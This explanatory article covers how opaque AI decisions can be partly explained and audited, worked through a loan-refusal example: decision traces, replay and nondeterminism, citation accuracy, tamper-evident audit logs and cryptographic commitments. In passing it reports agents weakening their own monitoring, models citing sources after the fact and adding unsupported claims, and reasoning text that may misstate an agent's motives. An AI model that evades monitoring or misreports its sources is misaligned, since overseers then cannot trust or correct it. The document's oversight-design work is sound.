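# Partial explanations of opaque AI systems: decision traces, audit logs, confidence scores and post-hoc explanations

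## What can be known about a decision made by an opaque model

An opaque model is an AI model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the model is too complex or because its owner withholds access. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate risks and recommend decisions. People who work with the results often have to act on an output, or defend it later, without seeing how the model produced it. They rely instead on partial substitutes: a trace of the steps behind the output, a protected record of what the system did, a confidence score, or an explanation that a separate method produced afterwards. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces research on the problem to the 1970s, when the hand-written rules of "expert systems" grew too complex for users to follow.

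A lender might screen loan applications with a model it rents from a software company. The model recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether to uphold the refusal. The officer is the operator, the person who sees an AI output and must act on it or overrule it. A year later, an auditor who has met neither the applicant nor the officer must judge whether the decision was sound. By then, the software company may have replaced the model and the officer may have forgotten the case.

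### Why full transparency is out of reach

Full transparency would show the officer and the auditor every input and intermediate step between application and refusal, and the weight of each, in terms a person can follow and check. A short list of if-then rules allows this. Much larger conventional programs do too, given enough time, according to *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise on what "explaining" an AI decision can mean. A large neural network does not. Its developers choose how it learns, but training sets its internal values, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". The software company could print them all for the auditor, but they would not help the auditor understand the refusal. As Beaudouin and colleagues point out, transparency can simply mean that information is available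 as it stands, and someone must still make it intelligible.

Often nobody outside the company is allowed to see the model's numbers. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for functions that are either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. Companies have a commercial motive for secrecy, since one that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers switched to a simple model they could read. The loan officer may therefore face a model that is opaque only because a contract keeps it secret.

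As of late 2026, mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals, still cannot fully explain how a model reaches a decision. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and list incompleteness and scale among the open problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a tool that reads out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, though a list of concepts falls well short of explaining a decision. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata from the startup Goodfire, is more hopeful. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, it estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron-level units have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded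 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article on the dispute. Both figures can be right, because knowing what single neurons respond to is different from knowing how they combine to produce an output. Two leading teams have adopted more modest goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards safety work that produces benefits within about 18 months. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks fully and cites steady progress on simpler and more rigorous circuits.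 It presents full understanding as something still to be achieved, so loan officers cannot yet use it.

### Four narrower questions

The officer and the auditor can get answers to smaller questions. An auditor will first ask what happened. A decision trace lets someone reconstruct which data, model version, settings, steps and people produced the refusal. It might show that the model used last year's income figure, or that the officer spent forty seconds on the file.

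A trace is of little use if someone could have edited it after a complaint, so the auditor also has to ask whether the record can be trusted. An audit log is a time-ordered record of a system's events, kept for others to check later, and much of its design is meant to protect against gaps and alteration. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that traceability and auditability generally both require logs.

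The officer has more use for a confidence score, which is a stated or computed estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. If the scores match how often the system is right, a refusal at 55% gives more reason for a second look than one at 98%. Both people also want to know which facts about the applicant drove the result. A post-hoc explanation is an account of this, produced after the decision by a method or model separate from the computation itself. It may give each input a number for its share in the output, or name a change to the application that would have led to approval.

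Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The lender can have a perfect, tamper-proof record of a refusal made for nonsensical reasons, and a model can be confident and correct for reasons that nobody can state.

### Explanation by degrees

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that the right level of explanation varies from case to case. They propose starting with the context (who the audience is, how the system operates, how much harm it could do, what the law requires), then looking at the available technical tools, and only then choosing the form of the explanation. Their example is a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Engineers investigating the crash need a detailed record of all the vehicle's decision-making. That record would overwhelm the driver, who in the moment needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

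Beaudouin and colleagues also separate global explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from local ones, which concern a single decision. A loan officer reviewing one application mostly needs a short local explanation. An auditor needs both kinds, because a refusal that looks reasonable on its own may be part of an unreasonable pattern. Explanations also have costs, including those of creating and storing decision logs, and they hold that an explanation is socially useful only when its benefits exceed its total costs. That principle is hard to apply when the lender bears most of the cost and the applicant gets much of the benefit.

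Debevoise distinguishes five kinds of explainability. Process explainability covers the steps in the process and the roles of people and AI in them. Design explainability covers the model's purpose, training and main features, while data explainability covers the data used to train and run it. Model explainability covers the inner mechanisms that caused a particular output, and rationale explainability covers the factors that weighed most. In the post's example, an applicant who is refused a mortgage learns that the credit score was low, the debts were high relative to income and the collateral was insufficient. This is enough to check the facts, appeal or prepare a better application. US credit law requires specific reasons of this kind, but not an explanation of how every factor combined.

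Debevoise argues that people could not meet the higher standard either. A loan officer who rejects an applicant cannot say exactly how much her general view of the economy counted, or why she doubted that the applicant's side income would last. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands from a model what no human decision-maker supplies, but it is less convincing as reassurance about the reasons that come with a model's output. In Debevoise's closing example, a tool for scoring job applications could list the two factors that weighed most heavily. Yet Debevoise warns in the same post that a language model asked why it gave an answer will almost certainly reply inaccurately. Many people need only a short list of reasons, which is also the information whose accuracy is hardest to establish.

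### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong without its reader being able to tell. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model refused a loan because the applicant's debts are too high. This is plausible because officers reason this way themselves, but the model may have responded instead to the applicant's short time in their current job.

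Comparing the explanation with the model's outputs may not expose the error. In the lender's past files, everyone with debts above 40% of income might also have held their job for less than two years, and everyone else might have held theirs for longer. A model that uses only job tenure and a rule that uses only debt would then refuse the same people. The debt rule would reproduce every decision but misstate the cause. The difference would appear only when someone applied with, for example, heavy debts and ten years in the same job.

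Rudin sees this mistake in ProPublica's well-known investigation of COMPAS. The news organisation built a simple linear model of the tool's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of a tool that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations, but she cannot prove it because the tool is proprietary.

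Some explanations mislead by leaving out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Each map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label, as Rudin says many do, make the method look more informative than it is.

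A faithful explanation can be most useful when it seems absurd. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which pneumonia patients might develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. The team tried neural networks and a method that produced readable rules. One rule would have sent home patients who had asthma. The doctors could see at once that something was wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An explanation tuned to sound sensible would have hidden that rule.

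### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and use inherently interpretable ones. The designer of an interpretable model limits it to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few scored factors. The model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. A separate explanation cannot offer the same guarantee, because one that matched the opaque model completely would be equivalent to it, and a lender could use it instead. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a loan officer cannot tell whether a particular applicant's case is one of them.

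Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are generally less accurate than opaque ones, particularly for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as income or number of past arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results mattered more, because it let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions. In criminal justice, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Mistakes are also more likely on long forms. Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

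Rudin gives another reason, which applies directly to the loan officer. People who make decisions often have information that the model lacks. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. Similarly, a loan officer might learn that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month. She can check on a readable scorecard whether the new salary would change the result, but with an opaque score she has to guess how much to adjust it.

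The reply is that this argument holds only for structured data. No inherently interpretable model performs comparably to the opaque ones for language, images or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post that gives its authors' own views, recommends readable models whenever possible but still describes a trade-off between performance and interpretability for image recognition and language. The pneumonia project showed a similar trade-off, as its neural networks were right more often than the readable rules, at least on the hospital's data.

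This may not be permanent. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Researchers found small circuits they could understand in these networks, but only for simple behaviours. Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box* quotes Bryon Aragam, who believes that even the biggest, deepest network can be built to be interpretable from the start. Rudin herself makes a more limited claim, that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy in computer vision. The reply is therefore weaker than it sounds for image classification, but it holds for now for general-purpose language models and agents, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work.

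Whether Rudin's argument applies to the lender depends on the model's inputs. If the model scores income, debts and repayment history, the argument applies, and the lender ought to explain why a scorecard would not do. If it is a language model reading bank statements and employers' letters, the reply to it applies, and the officer and auditor again have only partial substitutes. The lender could also split the job, using a language model to extract figures from the documents and a scorecard to make the decision. Only the extraction would then be opaque, and a clerk could check the figures against the originals.

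### Reliance and synergy

Anything the officer receives with the refusal should improve her decisions, and her agreement with the model is a poor measure of whether it does. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and someone knows the correct answer to each. (A real lender seldom does for refusals, since an applicant who gets no loan never has the chance to repay it.) The officer follows 72 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so she is correct in 72 + 4 = 76 cases.

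Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, which the officer does in 16 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, or 80%. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, which she does in 8 of the other 80 cases, or 10%. Human-AI synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The AI alone gets 80 cases right, so if the officer would get 70 right unaided, the pair needs more than 80 for synergy. Together they get 76, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI would.

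Now the lender adds an explanation to each recommendation, and she follows 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Her score rises to 77 and underreliance halves to 5%, but overreliance rises to 95%. Anyone who looked only at the score would see a small success and miss that she now catches one of the AI's twenty errors instead of four. Catching errors is a large part of why the lender employs her.

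| 100 cases, AI right in 80 | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Score | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer without explanations | 72 | 16 | 76 | 10% | 80% |
| Officer with explanations | 76 | 19 | 77 | 5% | 95% |
| Officer who always agrees | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| Officer who catches half the errors | 76 | 10 | 86 | 5% | 50% |

The joint score in the table equals the AI's 80, plus the errors the officer catches, minus the right answers she rejects. That gives 80 + 4 − 8 in the first row and 80 + 1 − 4 in the second. An explanation that only makes her agree with the AI more often shrinks both adjustments and moves the joint score towards 80, which the lender could have had without an officer. For the score to exceed 80, the errors she catches must outnumber the right answers she rejects. An explanation can help her do that only if it reads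 differently when the AI is wrong, and one that is merely plausible will be equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong.

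## Decision traceability: reconstructing how an output came about

To find out how the loan refusal came about, the auditor has to follow the application through every step from the applicant's documents to the refusal letter. The model is only one of those steps and may not be the one that went wrong.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read each applicant's documents and estimate the risk of default. The trace starts with the input data, here a tax return and three payslips, and records the date of each file and that the applicant uploaded them. A small program then preprocesses the files into figures the model can use. It takes an annual income of $48,000 from last year's tax return, although the payslips imply $61,000. The trace should keep the original files with the extracted figure. Otherwise the auditor will see what the model received but not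 that a better number was available.

Next, the software assembles the prompt, the text the model works from. The trace records the version of the prompt's standing instructions, the exact version of the model and its settings. The software also retrieves two pages of the lender's credit policy and adds them to the prompt, so the trace must include their wording on that day. The model then makes a tool call (a request to another program) for a report from a credit reference agency. The trace must include both the request and the reply so that the auditor can tell an empty credit history from a failed request.

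The model estimates the risk of default at 14%. The lender refuses applications above a threshold of 12%. Until last month the threshold was 15%, so the same score would have led to an approval. The loan officer upholds the recommendation forty seconds after seeing it. If she had overridden it, the trace would include her name, the time and her reason.

The auditor now has two leads, the outdated income and the lower threshold, and both are outside the model. An explanation of the model alone might have shown that low income raised the risk, but not that the income figure was a year old. In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022) argue that explainable AI research in general concentrates on how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, while people also need to know about events before and after the model ran.

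### The refusal as a graph

A list of steps in order does not show which step depended on which. A provenance graph does, because it links each item to whatever it came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for such graphs called PROV. It dates from April 2013, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. The data model in W3C's *PROV-DM* has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a number or a letter. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. In these terms, the refusal looks like this:

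| From | PROV link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter (entity) | wasGeneratedBy | Officer's review (activity) |
| Officer's review | wasAssociatedWith | Loan officer (agent) |
| Loan officer | actedOnBehalfOf | Lender (agent) |
| Officer's review | used | Recommendation to refuse (entity) |
| Recommendation to refuse | wasGeneratedBy | Threshold check (activity) |
| Threshold check | used | Risk score of 14%, threshold of 12% (entities) |
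| Risk score | wasGeneratedBy | Model run (activity) |
| Model run | wasAssociatedWith | Software company (agent) |
| Model run | used | Income figure, prompt, model version, policy pages, credit report (entities) |
| Income figure | wasDerivedFrom | Last year's tax return (entity) |

The links run backwards in time, so the auditor can start at the letter and trace it back to the tax return. The auditor can also work forward from the program that picked the wrong income figure to every other applicant it affected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade securities, illustrates this with an invented case. A trading agent reads a doctored headline about Nvidia, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares on two later days. An investigator who starts from the eventual loss can trace it back to the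 headline, then forward to both purchases, and can leave an unrelated bond trade alone. None of the systems in the survey records which decisions relied on which stored belief, so investigators cannot yet trace their decisions this way.

A graph can also supply the reasons in a refusal letter. Huynh and colleagues worked with a credit rating agency on the case of a bank that rejects a credit card application. Their software looks up the relevant facts in the graph and uses fixed rules to put them into sentences. Developers needed as little as two hours to set up each sentence. Huynh's team chose not to have generative AI write the sentences because it can produce false statements.

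Reconstructing a decision depends on how the files are ordered and linked as much as on the files themselves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 run records from a system that develops trading strategies. A language model acted as the auditor and had to find specified pieces of evidence. When the records were ordered by stage and linked, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were in no particular order and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no decision could be replayed in either case. The test capped the number of lookups, so a patient human auditor might find more in the unordered files.

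Few systems record enough to draw the whole graph. Ren and colleagues checked the studies in their survey for five things an auditor needs to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's stated reasoning, the model version and configuration, the link between an order and its purpose, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. The systems studied are mostly research prototypes, and a bank's own systems may log more.

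### Checking the record by replay

Replay means running the same input again and comparing the result with the record. If the auditor reruns the loan application and gets a score of 14% again, the trace probably contains everything that affected the score. A score of 6% would suggest that the record is incomplete or that something has changed since.

Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that what a replay can establish depends on what the auditor holds fixed. In a live replay, the model queries the credit agency again and may receive a report that includes a year of new payments, so the replay tests how the system would treat the applicant today. To check the original decision, the auditor has to supply the stored reply instead, and needs a rule for cases where the model makes a request it did not make the first time.

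The auditor must also decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented financial tasks. On the task of handling faulty data records, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. (These runs left random sampling at the provider's default.) In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run ended in a decision to quarantine the record, but only one included a call to escalate the case to a person. Even the agreement on "quarantine" is doubtful, because the test software filled in that label whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer, and the logs do not record when it did so.

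Replaying a decision more times is more likely to reveal differences in its output. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs only 43% of the time. A supplier's assurance that its decisions "replay consistently" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the number of runs.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

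A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so a replay ought to reproduce every word.

Rerunning a model on the same prompt often does not reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

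The same loan application can get slightly different token scores at a busy hour and at night because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers.

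Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel operations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that common explanation because repeating the same multiplication on the same chip always gives exactly the same result. This helps auditors, since engineers can design around batch size.

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 (0.19%) changed, all among the 4.3% with the closest scores. But if every token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 61% of 500-token answers would differ somewhere, and one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.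 When Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations.

Engineers can restore repeatability, but the model then runs more slowly or uses more memory. A fixed seed, the starting number for the random choices, makes sampling repeatable, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it does not prevent rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source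 program for running language models. Engineers can also compute with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did this, they saw no changed tokens, but it took roughly twice the memory and computation. The variation that Yuan and colleagues had measured also almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

A quick test can miss instability. One model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined was perfectly stable on texts of 512 tokens, but not on texts of 384 tokens in smaller batches. Even when the order of addition is fixed, a different chip or software version can produce a different result, so the trace should record both.

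A lender that rents its model usually cannot control any of this. The auditor can still replay the application 100 times and count the refusals. If 97 runs end in refusal, the recorded refusal was typical of the system. If only 55 do, the applicant's result was close to a coin toss, which is more important to know than whether the record is accurate.

### Citations as traces

AI search and research tools cite sources for their statements. Each citation is a small trace that links a statement to the page it supposedly came from, so any reader can check it. Measurements of how often the page supports the statement vary widely.

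*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. In March and April 2026, the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker support for answers to health questions that September. It estimates that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that could be checked (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. The gap is partly due to the different questions, because Xu and colleagues used trending searches, many of them about sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used long medical queries. Xu and colleagues also used a more lenient test, accepting a claim if any page cited anywhere in the summary supported it.

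Research agents, which run many searches and write a report, have a similar problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a fact check. More searching lowered the pass rate, from 79% with at most two tool calls to 17% with 150 for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The check was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it.

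Other tests produced both higher and lower figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% in one benchmark, while the best system in another reached 65%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports 40% to 68% for three AI search engines. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers about the news, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

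Newer models still have this problem. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported claims in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases, even when given the source document. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did so less often than all four. Error rates vary by tool and question, but with any of these results a loan officer would still need to open the source.

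Records of the intermediate steps can show where citations go wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent in three research systems received with what it passed on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report from the others' notes. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported content and the rest were citation mistakes. These shares are approximate, because the automated checker agreed with human judges on 76% of sentences.

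A citation may misrepresent where an answer came from even when it supports the answer. A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that fits, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) refined that paper's test for post-rationalization in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave a model a question and five passages, and noted which passage it cited. Then they copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

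The citation moved in about 14% of cases on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan tested only small models, so the rates may not hold for commercial tools. Agnoli and colleagues found a hint of the same behaviour in Google's summaries. The summaries' medical accuracy was unrelated to how well their sources supported them, and summaries without sources scored about as well as the rest. A citation is therefore more useful for checking whether a statement is true than for learning how the model arrived at it.

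### Tracing an output to training data

When a model answers from memory, the answer comes from somewhere in its training data. Text-matching tools search that data for passages that appear word for word in the output. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that it produced the output, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of documents. Influence methods estimate how the output would have changed if the developer had left a particular document out of training. Knowing for sure would require retraining the model without the document, which is too expensive for large models, so these methods rely on approximations. Both approaches need access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep private, so the lender's auditor could not use either without the developer's help.

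### What the trace leaves out

A complete trace records the sequence of events, but not why the model weighed its inputs as it did. In the graph of the refusal, the model run "used" both the income figure and the credit report, and those links would be the same even if one of the two had no effect on the score. An auditor who discovers the outdated income will naturally suspect that it caused the refusal, but the score may have been high because of a missed card payment. The auditor can test this by replaying the decision with $61,000 in place of $48,000. If the score reliably drops below 12%, the old figure made the difference. The replay does not show why that income raises the model's score so much, or whether the increase is justified.

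Often the lender cannot assemble the trace. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. In the loan case, the software company may have the prompt and the retrieved pages, the model's developer the version history, and the credit agency its original report. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log only the inputs and outputs, without the model version, the configuration or any later processing of the result.

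These gaps get worse over time. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) notes that financial firms may have to reproduce a decision months or years later, but Ren and colleagues warn that suppliers update hosted models without notice. A replay a year after the refusal may run on a different model under the same name. If the replay gives a different score, the auditor cannot tell whether the record was wrong or the model has changed.

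The lender can keep the applicant's files, the threshold and the officer's actions itself. It depends on contracts with its suppliers for the rest of the trace. These can require suppliers to report the exact model version with every output and to keep their records, protected against alteration, for as long as an applicant might complain. The lender has to agree these terms before the first application comes in, because an auditor cannot recover a version number that nobody stored.

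## Audit logs: recording decisions so that others can check them

Suppose the lender did keep everything. When the applicant complains, the lender gives the auditor a file that records the threshold as 12% on the day of the refusal. The lender wrote that file, has held it for a year and would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. An audit log should let the auditor check such a record without relying on the lender's honesty.

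### What an entry holds and who handles it

A loan score needs one log entry, but an agent needs one for every action because it may read dozens of pages and send several messages before anyone looks at its work. The table compares the entry for a loan score with one for an agent that collects missing documents from applicants and their employers.

| | Loan score | One action by the document agent |
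|---|---|---|
| Identity | Case number, time, officer | Run and step number, time, whoever started the run |
| Instructions | Prompt version, model version, settings | The same, plus what the agent had permission to do |
| Input | Files and figures the model received | The page, email or file the agent had just read |
| Output | Score, threshold, recommendation | The program it called and the exact content it sent |
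| What followed | Officer's decision and reason | The reply or error, any block by a safeguard, any human approval |

The software should make one log entry before an agent acts and another when the reply arrives. If the agent crashes just after sending an email, the log will still contain the attempt. The log should include the exact content of the email, because an auditor can't learn from "emailed employer" whether the email mentioned the applicant's debts. The log can also include the reasoning the model wrote before acting, although that text may misstate why it acted.

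The program that runs the model should write the entries, since a model that reports on itself may leave something out. That program should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. A separate team or an outside company should store the log, so that nobody who would gain from changing an entry can do so. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a log out of reach of the system it records. Security staff read the log in real time for signs of trouble, and auditors later look up disputed cases and sample others.

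### Making changes detectable

The lender still holds the log, and someone there may be able to change it. Cryptography can make such a change detectable, though it cannot prevent it. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same file always has the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

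In a hash chain, the software computes a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, recordᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. A toy hash function, for example, could multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record and keep the last two digits, with an initial hash of zero. Suppose the lender refused an applicant whose risk score of 11% was below the threshold, and later changes the score to 14% to hide the mistake.

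| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 86 | 9 | 07 |
| 3 | 6 | 08 | 6 | 55 |

An auditor who kept the original final hash, 08, will see that the log no longer matches it. With the toy function, the lender could restore the final hash to 08 by also changing the third score to 59, but nobody knows how to find a record that would restore the original hash under SHA-256.

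If the lender holds the only copy of the hashes, the chain doesn't prevent undetected tampering, because the lender could change the score and recompute every later hash in seconds. If the lender sends the auditor the latest hash every evening, it can no longer change older entries unnoticed. It can still rewrite entries made since the previous evening, so the interval should be short.

To check one refusal against a chain, the auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the one on file, which means handling other applicants' records. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains. In a log of eight records, A to H, the lender can prove that C belongs by supplying C and three hashes: the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The auditor hashes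 C, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final result with the root.

Proving that a record is in a log of eight takes three hashes, because 8 = 2³. For a log of 1,048,576 records, or 2²⁰, it takes 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one more hash. The other applicants' data stays private if each record includes a secret random number. Without one, someone could guess the contents of a record and test the guess against its hash.

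Neither structure can establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The year-old income of $48,000 would pass every check. Nor can either reveal an event that was never logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off both the safety filters on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models and the logging of suspicious exchanges. A hash chain over that log would have been intact despite the missing entries.

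Anthropic could fill the gap because it still had the raw transcripts. It used a model to search them, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Independent counts can expose missing entries sooner. The auditor could compare the number of logged decisions with the number of letters the lender sent, or with the number of model runs on the software company's bill. The lender could also print the hash of each decision in the applicant's letter. If the log has no matching hash, the applicant has evidence that the lender left the decision out.

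### Proving which model made the decision

An auditor who trusts the log may still doubt which model made the decision. An entry can name "version 4.2", but the software company could have used a different model under that name. Showing the auditor the model might expose a trade secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose that firms use cryptography to commit to their decision rules in advance. They argue that publishing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner to account.

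Before the first application arrives, the company picks a secret random number r and publishes the commitment c = H(model, r). The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and outsiders cannot test guesses against it without r. The company also cannot switch models later, because no other model it could find would produce the same c. If a court orders an investigation, the company can give the model and r to an expert, who recomputes the hash and reruns the model on the disputed application.

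If a model samples its answers at random, the company must also commit to the source of the randomness. Otherwise it could rerun an application with different seeds until the model rejected it, then log only that run, and every fact in the entry would still be true. One remedy is to combine a seed the company fixed in advance with a number from outside, such as a public lottery draw, so that neither side can choose the final seed.

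A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about its model without showing the model to anyone, even the expert. Here the statement is that some model matches c and gives this application a score of 14%. The company's software rewrites the model's run as a very large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The auditor's software checks combinations of these equations at random points, where an incorrect run would almost certainly fail.

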